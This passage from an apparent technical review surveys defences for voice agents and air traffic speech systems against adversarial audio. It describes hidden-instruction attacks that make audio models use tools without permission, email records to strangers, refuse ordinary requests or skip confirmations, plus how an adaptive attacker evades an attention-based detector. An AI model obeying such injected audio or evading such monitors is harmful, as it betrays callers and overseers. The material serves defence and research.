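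Speed was the smaller problem. The guard took 0.136 seconds, so in the earlier example an agent that waited for it would reply after about 1.04 seconds, just past the one-second target. Blocking a request saved time because the request never reached the language model. For requests that every model refused, the researchers estimated that the average time fell from about 2.1 to 1.3 seconds, not counting the time for scoring.

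A defensive prompt needs no extra model and made refusals shorter. It was also the stronger defence, but it raised the share of harmless requests the models refused from 17% to 46%. *JALMBench* (2025), another comparison of defences for audio language models, also found that the more effective defensive prompts reduced accuracy more on ordinary questions. Filters on the model's answers reduce accuracy only slightly, but they cannot run until there is an answer to check.

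Feng's group did not test any commercial system, deployed real-time assistant or full-duplex model. Full-duplex models leave no pause in which to run a guard.

### A more accurate guard that takes longer

Kang and colleagues' AudioGuard system checks sound and words in parallel. A large Whisper model transcribes the speech and a small language model classifies the text, while another classifier detects certain voices and noises. Written rules combine the results, so an operator can block a type of content only when a certain kind of voice speaks it, and can change that rule without retraining anything.

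AudioGuard averaged 87% accuracy across its developers' own tests and four outside collections. Google's Gemini 3, which the researchers prompted to act as a judge, averaged 74%, and OpenAI's GPT-Audio 67%. Much of the gap comes from the developers' own tests, where recognising voices and sounds as well as words improves the score. On the outside collections, AudioGuard led the better of the two by 1 to 6 percentage points.

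The guard took 1.4 seconds per clip on a workstation graphics card, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio, though those two times include the trip to a remote service. For a voice agent, 1.4 seconds is still 14 times the spare time in the example. Running the guard in parallel would help less than with VoiceSHIELD, because the verdict would arrive about a second after the agent started speaking. The guard would suit a check before a payment, where callers tolerate a pause.

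### Hidden instructions and six results against them

In Feng's tests, the caller was the attacker, whereas *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* studies a third party who alters a recording that the user then plays to the assistant. Across the 13 models tested, the AudioHijack attack succeeded in 79% to 96% of trials on average, depending on the kind of misbehaviour it aimed to cause. These ranged from refusing to help to using tools without permission.

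The attack partly carried over to commercial services. The researchers prepared recordings on open models, kept 50 that worked for each kind of misbehaviour and sent them to agents from Microsoft and Mistral. On two agents with a close open counterpart, 52% to 98% of the recordings worked. On a larger Mistral agent, which shares the open model's audio encoder but not its language model, 14% to 65% worked. Unauthorised tool use succeeded in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials on the three agents. These rates are for recordings that had already succeeded once, so new recordings would succeed somewhat less often.

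The attacker needed the weights (internal parameters) of the target model or a closely related one, and about ten seconds of sound to alter. On one model, ten-second recordings succeeded at least 75% of the time for every kind of misbehaviour, but with 7.5-second recordings the rate fell as low as 63%. Preparing a one-minute recording took 32 minutes on two data-centre processors, but the attacker can do this beforehand.

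Ten seconds should also be enough time for a detector that accumulates evidence, provided the sound contains evidence it can measure. The researchers' six defence results suggest that the difficulty is a lack of such evidence.

| Countermeasure | When its signal is available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of hidden instructions in the model's prompt | No signal; works from the start | Attack success fell by less than 7 points for most misbehaviours |
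| Hide part of the sound and compare the model's predictions | After the recording ends, with a second pass | Score of 0.71 to 0.85; equal error rate 21% to 36% |
| Distort the sound and compare the model's predictions (WaveGuard) | After the recording ends, with a second pass | Score below 0.6 |
| Ask the model to review its own answer | After the complete answer | Caught 28% of attacks; flagged 4% of harmless cases |
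| Inspect the model's attention | While the model generates its answer | Caught 93% of attacks; 98% of flags were right |
| Inspect attention, against an adaptive attacker | While the model generates its answer | Caught 69% of attacks; 90% of flags were right |

With 0.5 as the score for guessing, neither method that compares predictions comes close to what a busy channel would need.

The attention detector did best because it measures the shift in attention that the attack relies on. To produce each word of its answer, a language model gives weights to everything it has received so far. A hijacked model gives more weight than usual to the altered recording and less to the user's request. The detector subtracts the weights on the request from those on the recording in every layer of the network, compresses the differences into a few numbers, and uses a simple classifier to separate hijacked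 answers from normal ones.

An attacker who knew about the detector could draw less of the model's attention, which cut detection from 93% to 69% while lowering the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. Assuming half the test cases were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless answers, and nearly 8% once the attacker adapted. Attacks are probably so rare in practice that nearly all the flags would be false.

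The attention detector examines weights that do not exist until the model begins to answer, so a speech-to-speech agent could say a few words before the detector had anything to check. A tool call is easier to stop because the model has to write out the whole request before any software can execute it. By then the weights are available, and the system can hold the request until the check finishes.

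In the experiments, the user's request and the altered recording were separate inputs, so the researchers knew which weights to subtract from which. A live phone call carries the caller's words and any hostile sound in one signal, so the detector would need to be adapted to that case and tested again.

### Changing what happens inside the model

Other defences act on the model's internal signals instead of only reading them. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (September 2026) investigated why jailbreaks work on audio language models. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal state. In the middle and later layers, it could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model went on to comply. The chance that the model would start a refusal stayed near zero throughout. On their account, the model has information about the risk but does not turn it into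 a refusal.

Their system adds a small network, the gate, to one middle layer. The gate reads the internal state at the last piece of the prompt and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g passes a threshold, small added components in later layers push the model towards refusing:

new state = old state + α × g × correction

The system raises α, the strength of the correction, until the model meets a set criterion for refusing. Applying the correction to every input, without the gate, raised one model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points with the gate.

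With the defence, the average share of unsafe answers across six models and three collections of attacks fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the tested collection was left out of the training, the average was 2.6%, but Mistral's Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers to 10% and 13% of the attacks in two of the collections, about half as many as without the defence.

The group calls the extra refusals marginal, at 6.3 percentage points on average, but Voxtral Small's refusals of harmless requests more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The group also compared AEGIS with older defences on Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for each collection of attacks, and the change in refusals of harmless requests in percentage points.

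| Defence | AJailBench | *JALMBench* | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| Transcribe first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

ALMGuard adds a prepared signal to selected frequency bands of the sound to trigger the model's own safety behaviour. SARSteer shifts the model's internal state towards refusal. Neither method retrains the model, and ALMGuard's signal could in principle be added to the sound as it arrives. In this test, however, ALMGuard gave no protection, and SARSteer made the model refuse most harmless requests. The developers of a rival system ran these comparisons, and older methods often do worse in such tests than in their own papers.

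Transcribing the audio first stopped most of the SACRED-Bench attacks, which here were conversations between several speakers. But it nearly doubled the unsafe answers on *JALMBench*, perhaps because clean text made disguised requests easier for the model to follow. The defensive prompt also did far worse here than the one in Feng's test, which cut successful attacks by about three quarters. The two tests used different prompts, attacks and judges, so an operator would have to measure the effect on its own agent.

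The gate in AEGIS is tiny and should add almost no computation, although the paper reports no timings. But the gate reads the end of the prompt, so it can't reach a verdict until the caller has finished. The paper does not test attackers who knew about the gate. Someone with the model's weights could try to keep the risk score low, much as the adaptive attacker did with the attention detector.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against optimised perturbations. In its tests, these attacks succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni, while the same requests never worked in clean speech or with random noise added. The researchers reasoned that the attacks exploit a minority of neurons that are unusually sensitive to noise. They ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed under perturbation and selected between 0.1% and 20% of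 them.

The defence then overwrites those neurons' activity with the values that clean audio would have produced. A live system has no clean copy, so the group substitutes a denoised version of the same sound. This requires a denoiser and another pass through at least part of the model before the main pass can continue. Two variants avoid both by adding a constant to the sensitive neurons' activity or switching them off. The group reports robustness of up to 99% with little effect on ordinary tasks. Like purification, patching leaves the spoken words intact, so it would not stop a plainly spoken instruction.

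### Guards that read unfinished text

Text chatbots have the same timing problem at their output, because users read an answer while the model is still writing it. Guards for this output have become very fast. StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues trained to predict harm from a partial answer, needs 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than an 8-billion-parameter language model takes to produce its next token.

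For each partial answer in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, an existing guard scored all 16, and the average became the target it learned to predict. An opening such as "The" therefore gets a low score even if the full answer turned out to be harmful, while an opening that nearly always leads to harm gets a high one.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks one sentence or clause at a time. The system buffers each chunk and shows it only after the guard approves it, while the language model writes the next one. In tests, an average answer had 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping to check after every chunk would add 576 milliseconds in total. Checking while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model wrote no faster than 160 tokens a second.

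A voice agent that writes text before speaking it gives the guard even more time. A ten-token chunk takes about three seconds to say, so the guard has plenty of time to check every chunk after the first. The first chunk must be written and checked before the agent can speak. At 160 tokens a second, writing it would take about 63 milliseconds and checking it 36, almost all of the 100 milliseconds left in the example. At 80 tokens a second, the agent would miss the one-second target.

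SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences, and it flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. A voice agent that stopped whenever it was flagged would cut off about one safe answer in 13, sometimes in the middle.

Yu's group points out that speech generated directly as sound has no explicit sentence boundaries, so a guard would need another way to divide it. Some full-duplex models produce text alongside their speech, and a guard could read that text if it reliably matches what the caller hears.

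Less of this carries over to incoming sound, though the speed does. A streaming recogniser like Mistral's can output a piece of a word every 80 milliseconds, so a guard that decides in 10 milliseconds could judge each update of the transcript. But the recogniser may later revise the words that led to a verdict, and neither guard was trained on partial transcripts of speech. StreamGuard checks a user's input only once the text is complete.

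Prediction is also harder for a request than for an answer. Kavumba's group could estimate how an answer would continue by sampling continuations from the language models that write them, but a caller's next sentence depends on the caller. If an attacker asks about the weather and then demands the system prompt, a well-calibrated guard would estimate a low risk of harm until the demand begins, because requests that open with a question about the weather are almost always harmless.

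Guards that read text also miss attacks whose effects look innocent. In the AudioHijack study, models reviewing their own answers almost never noticed attacks that made them refuse a request or say that they could not hear. They did better with openly malicious answers. A guard on the output would miss the same kinds of attack. It may also allow a well-formed request to email someone a calendar, which is an attack only if the user didn't ask for it.

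## What can the rest of the system do when the defence is late or wrong?

The rest of the system can hold back risky actions, ask someone to confirm them, compare the sound with other evidence or restrict what the software may do. None of these measures depends on recognising hostile sound, so they can help even if every audio check misses the attack. They take time, reduce convenience or require staff, and an attacker can use some of them to harm the system.

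### Reply at once, act later

A voice agent can answer immediately but hold a payment or an email until slower checks finish. Two recent speech models have features that would suit such a hold. With *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a developer can write a filler sentence for each tool, long enough to cover the tool's usual running time. The model in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) may say work is starting but must not claim success before the task is complete, so a caller wouldn't hear that a refund is on its way before a check blocks it.

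The check can examine the tool request instead of the sound. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard that executes each request, refuses it or asks the user a question. This guard added 1.57 seconds per step to the agent's 3.75 seconds, while one that only labels requests safe or unsafe added 0.15 seconds. The test tasks averaged 5.5 steps, so the slower guard would add nearly nine seconds per task if it checked every step, and much less if it checked only the steps that send, pay or delete something. Like the output guards described earlier, this check misses an attack if the request looks normal.

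Some developers are trying to make agents act sooner. In *Heard Enough to Act*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call tools while the caller is still talking. Its correct calls started 1.8 to 2.0 seconds earlier, on average, than those of a system that waited for the caller to finish. In synthetic conversations without any attack, 59% of the model's early calls were unnecessary, as were about two thirds of the calls made by the system that waited. Tool calls therefore need a check even when the system waits for the caller to finish.

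A compromise is to start only tools that read information early. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution*, did this on a phone and cut the median wait for a reply from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. They also tested 24 requests in which the speaker changed course partway through. The system started 21 searches early in these tests and all were wasted, but none could alter a calendar or an alarm.

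Even a web search can do harm during an attack, because the query goes to an outside server. In tests of AudioHijack, an attack that hides instructions in audio, three models ran the attacker's chosen web search in 91% to 100% of trials. Lookups that stay within the company's own systems are safer to run before the defence has finished checking the audio.

### Ask before acting

The system can ask the caller "Shall I go ahead?" before it acts, which adds a few seconds. Xu and colleagues mention a commercial service, Yuma Voice AI, whose agent gets verbal confirmation before it changes an address or issues a refund. Confirmation catches ordinary misunderstandings, but it is weaker against adversarial audio because the "yes" comes through the same microphone and goes to the same model as the attack.

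Voxtral-Mini, the model that often asked before sending an email, still completed the calendar theft in 59% of trials, compared with 89% to 96% for attacks that needed only one tool. On the other two models, the calendar theft worked about as often as the simpler attacks, so asking probably explains most of the drop. But asking was left to Voxtral-Mini itself, and a hijacked model can skip that step.

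A stronger design puts the rule in the software that sends the email. That software could require approval through another channel, such as a message to the customer's registered phone that shows the recipient and the contents. The customer might take 10 to 30 seconds to respond, so this approval step suits rare actions with serious consequences. It fails if people approve without reading or if the attacker has the phone.

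### Compare the sound with something else

The system can check whether a transcript makes sense by comparing it with radar data and flight plans. CORDIS reports that a recogniser combined with radar data correctly identified 97% of the aircraft call signs that controllers used. The data is already available when the controller speaks, so the comparison adds almost no delay.

*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter Spanish prototype that highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete call sign and found it in the flight plans. In tests it never highlighted the wrong aircraft, but it missed many call signs, and controllers said they would accept occasional errors if it recognised more of the call signs. Under attack, such a check rules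 out aircraft that are not in the airspace, but it cannot rule out a different aircraft that is.

A camera that detects flashing lights could help confirm a siren, but only when it has a clear view. A car most needs its microphones when buildings block that view, so if it ignored every siren that its cameras could not confirm, it would miss many real ambulances.

Voice clearances could have a digital counterpart. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences for air taxis against forged radio calls, including cloned voices. One is to send advisories with a cryptographic signature, which shows who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. Another is for the aircraft to hold when sources disagree. The delay is the time it takes for the message to arrive and the crew to read it. Both the sender and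 the aircraft need the equipment, and an attacker who can create a mismatch can make the aircraft hold.

### Allow fewer words and fewer actions

Restricting which commands a speech recogniser can output adds almost no delay. The German Aerospace Center's recogniser uses radar, flight plan and weather data to predict which commands a controller might give next, and normally cannot output any others. An attacker can still turn one plausible altitude into another, and the restriction may exclude an unusual command in an emergency. Pinska-Chauvin's group wants the prediction to miss no more than 10% of commands.

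Permissions work similarly for voice agents. An agent that can email records only to the address on file cannot send them to a stranger, whatever audio it receives. A refund limit per call caps the loss from that call, but the system also needs a daily limit because the attacker can call back. Restrictions can't block a harmful action that the agent needs for its job.

### Hand over to a person or a safe default

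Handing over to a person takes as long as that person needs to understand the problem. In the simulations described earlier, controllers took 12 to 18 seconds to respond to a conflict alert. A default takes effect immediately, but designers have to choose what happens if nobody responds.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report a simulation in which 12 Austrian controllers handled arrivals at Vienna. A speech recogniser entered their commands into the labels beside each aircraft on the radar screen. If a controller did not correct an entry within ten seconds, the system accepted it. The recogniser missed or got wrong 7.5% of the commands. Controllers fixed about half of these, leaving 3.4% of commands wrong or missing.

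If the system discarded unconfirmed entries, a wrong altitude would become a missing one, which is probably easier to notice, but controllers would have to confirm every entry. Typing the entries by hand was not safer. The paper reports that 11.6% of hand-typed entries were wrong or missing, although its counts, 617 of 6,320, give 9.8%.

### A misheard altitude

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to flight level 120 (12,000 feet), and the pilot mishears it and reads back 130. Noise on the channel makes the recogniser transcribe the readback as 120, so the readback assistant raises no alert. The controller also misses the error.

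The system cannot hold the action, because the pilot already has the clearance. But many aircraft use Mode S, a radar data link, to report the altitude selected on the autopilot. Pinska-Chauvin's group suggests comparing Mode S data with the radar labels. The table assumes that the pilot selects the wrong level after 8 seconds, that radar updates every 5 seconds and that a correction takes 4 seconds to say. The other reaction times come from the studies described earlier.

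| Event | Seconds after the instruction |
|---|---|
| Pilot finishes the wrong readback | 4 |
| Readback assistant finds no error | 7 |
| Mode S comparison raises an alert | 8–13 |
| Controller starts the correction | 20–31 |
| Correction ends | 24–35 |
| Aircraft responds | 41–52 |

If an aircraft begins climbing after 17 seconds, at a rate of 2,000 feet a minute, it takes 77 seconds in total to pass 12,000 feet from 10,000. The correction arrives at least 25 seconds before that. From 11,000 feet, the aircraft passes 12,000 after 47 seconds, and the slowest correction arrives five seconds later, when the aircraft is about 170 feet too high.

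The comparison fails if the radar label is wrong too. If the recogniser had also transcribed the controller's instruction as 130, the label would match the pilot's selection and the software would raise no alert. Taking the controller's speech directly from the headset, before it goes out by radio, would make that attack harder.

### A request to send data

A customer phones a company's voice agent while a recording with a hidden instruction plays nearby. The instruction makes the agent try to email the customer's records to a stranger. The table uses the guard speeds and voice agent example from earlier sections, and an assumed 20 seconds for the customer to answer a message.

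| Event | Seconds after the caller stops talking |
|---|---|
| Agent says it is working on the request | 0.9 |
| Model finishes writing the email request | 1.0 |
| Software compares the recipient with the address on file | 1.0 |
| Guard that listens to the audio finishes | 1.8 |
| Guard that reads the request finishes | 2.6 |
| Customer answers the message on the registered phone | 22.6 |

Without any checks, the email would leave after one second. The address rule alone stops it, even if both guards are wrong. If customers sometimes need to send records to an accountant, the company can let the phone confirmation override the rule.

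The phone message also protects against a caller with a cloned voice, who would say yes to a spoken question. But the agent could still read the records aloud, so the hold has to cover fetching them as well as sending them. A slow check does little harm, because the call can end and the email can go out later.

### When no waiting state is safe

A car approaching a junction cannot postpone its decision, because both driving on and braking hard can cause a collision. In the hardest version of the earlier siren example, the ambulance is 50 metres (2.5 seconds) away when its siren first reaches the car, and the car needs all 2.5 seconds to stop.

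The remaining option is to gain time by slowing down before there is anything to detect. If the car slows from 36 to 18 km/h at junctions with blocked views, it needs only 1.25 seconds to stop. The sound takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, and a detector with a half-second window needs up to 0.72 seconds more, which leaves about 0.4 seconds for a defence. A detector with a 1.5-second window would still be too late. The car would have to slow down at every such junction, whether or not an ambulance is near.

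### How fallbacks become targets

An attacker who cannot make a system do something harmful may still be able to stop it from working. Suppose a company passes every call its detector flags to one of ten staff, and each call takes five minutes. An attacker who triggers the detector 120 times an hour keeps all ten busy, and real customers have to wait.

Switching off a recogniser also gives controllers more manual work. In the Vienna simulation, controllers spent 12,700 seconds entering commands by hand without the recogniser, a quarter of their working time, compared with 405 seconds with it. An attacker who got the recogniser switched off could bring back that workload at the busiest moment.

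Refusing a request is a common safe default, but attackers can trigger refusals too. In the AudioHijack tests on three commercial agents, recordings that had already worked on an open model made the agents refuse ordinary requests in 65% to 98% of trials. In 57% to 97% of trials, recordings made the agents behave as if they could not hear. Confirmations and permissions do not help here, because the agent takes no action for them to block.

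An attacker can also use up computing power. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, altered recordings almost inaudibly to keep speech models from ending their replies. On three open models, 83% to 87% of the altered recordings pushed the reply to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Replies were on average more than four times as long as normal. The words stayed largely the same, and much of the extra length was silence. If one call in ten triggered a reply that took 4.5 times as much computing, the total load would rise by 35%.

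The attackers had full access to each model, and only 7% to 13% of the recordings also worked on a different model. MP3 compression weakened the attack, so a telephone codec might too, although Cheng and colleagues warn that an attacker could account for such processing. The researchers limited replies to 1,024 tokens because of their computing budget, so replies might run longer without that limit. An operator can also limit reply length, and could end a reply after a few seconds of generated silence, but a strict limit would cut off some long answers.

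### The European air traffic safety assessment

European rules require a safety assessment before new technology enters air traffic control. Pinska-Chauvin's group assessed the safety of two speech recognition prototypes, the Spanish one and the one in the Vienna simulation. Some members of the group had helped build the prototypes.

The assessment identifies eight hazards. One is a significant delay, four are missed or wrong call signs, two are missed or wrong commands, and the last is a command shown for the wrong aircraft. The listed causes are unclear speech, recognition errors and component failures, and none is a deliberate attack. The paper says that speech recognition may create new cybersecurity vulnerabilities and leaves these to a local assessment at each site.

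Three air traffic controllers, along with designers and safety experts, judged that the hazards had no significant effect on safety, partly because controllers already have other monitoring tools. That judgement is reasonable for occasional errors. But the European method limits how often a hazard may occur per flight hour, which suits random faults better than attacks, because an attacker can choose the busiest moment and cause many errors at once.

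The assessment also sets deadlines that a defence would have to meet. The recogniser should deliver a call sign within one second of the end of the controller's transmission, and 99.9% of its other output in less than two seconds. The guard that needs 1.4 seconds per clip would miss the one-second deadline if it had to finish before the call sign appeared. In the Spanish simulation, even without a defence, information took up to 3.0 seconds to appear when the call sign came at the start of a message, and controllers found that too slow.

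### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This covers adversarial audio without naming it. Under the same article, backup or fail-safe plans can help make a system robust, so several of the measures in this section could count towards compliance.

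The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

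The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and ship equipment, because of the part of Annex I they fall under. Under the Omnibus, the laws for each sector will add matching requirements "in due course", and those who write several kinds of aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. Most customer service agents are probably not high-risk systems, so Article 15 would not cover them, even if they can issue refunds.

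The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and one meant only to assist users does not. A readback assistant sold to catch errors would probably qualify, but a live transcript sold as a convenience might not, even if pilots came to rely on it.

Neither Article 15 nor the Omnibus sets a test for live audio, and no published standard appears to set one. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses the law to help those writing the standards, but the standards are late, which is one reason given in the Omnibus for changing the Act. For now, a company that wants to show that its siren detector resists adversarial audio has to choose for itself which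 attacks to test, how loud they may be and how quickly the detector must respond.
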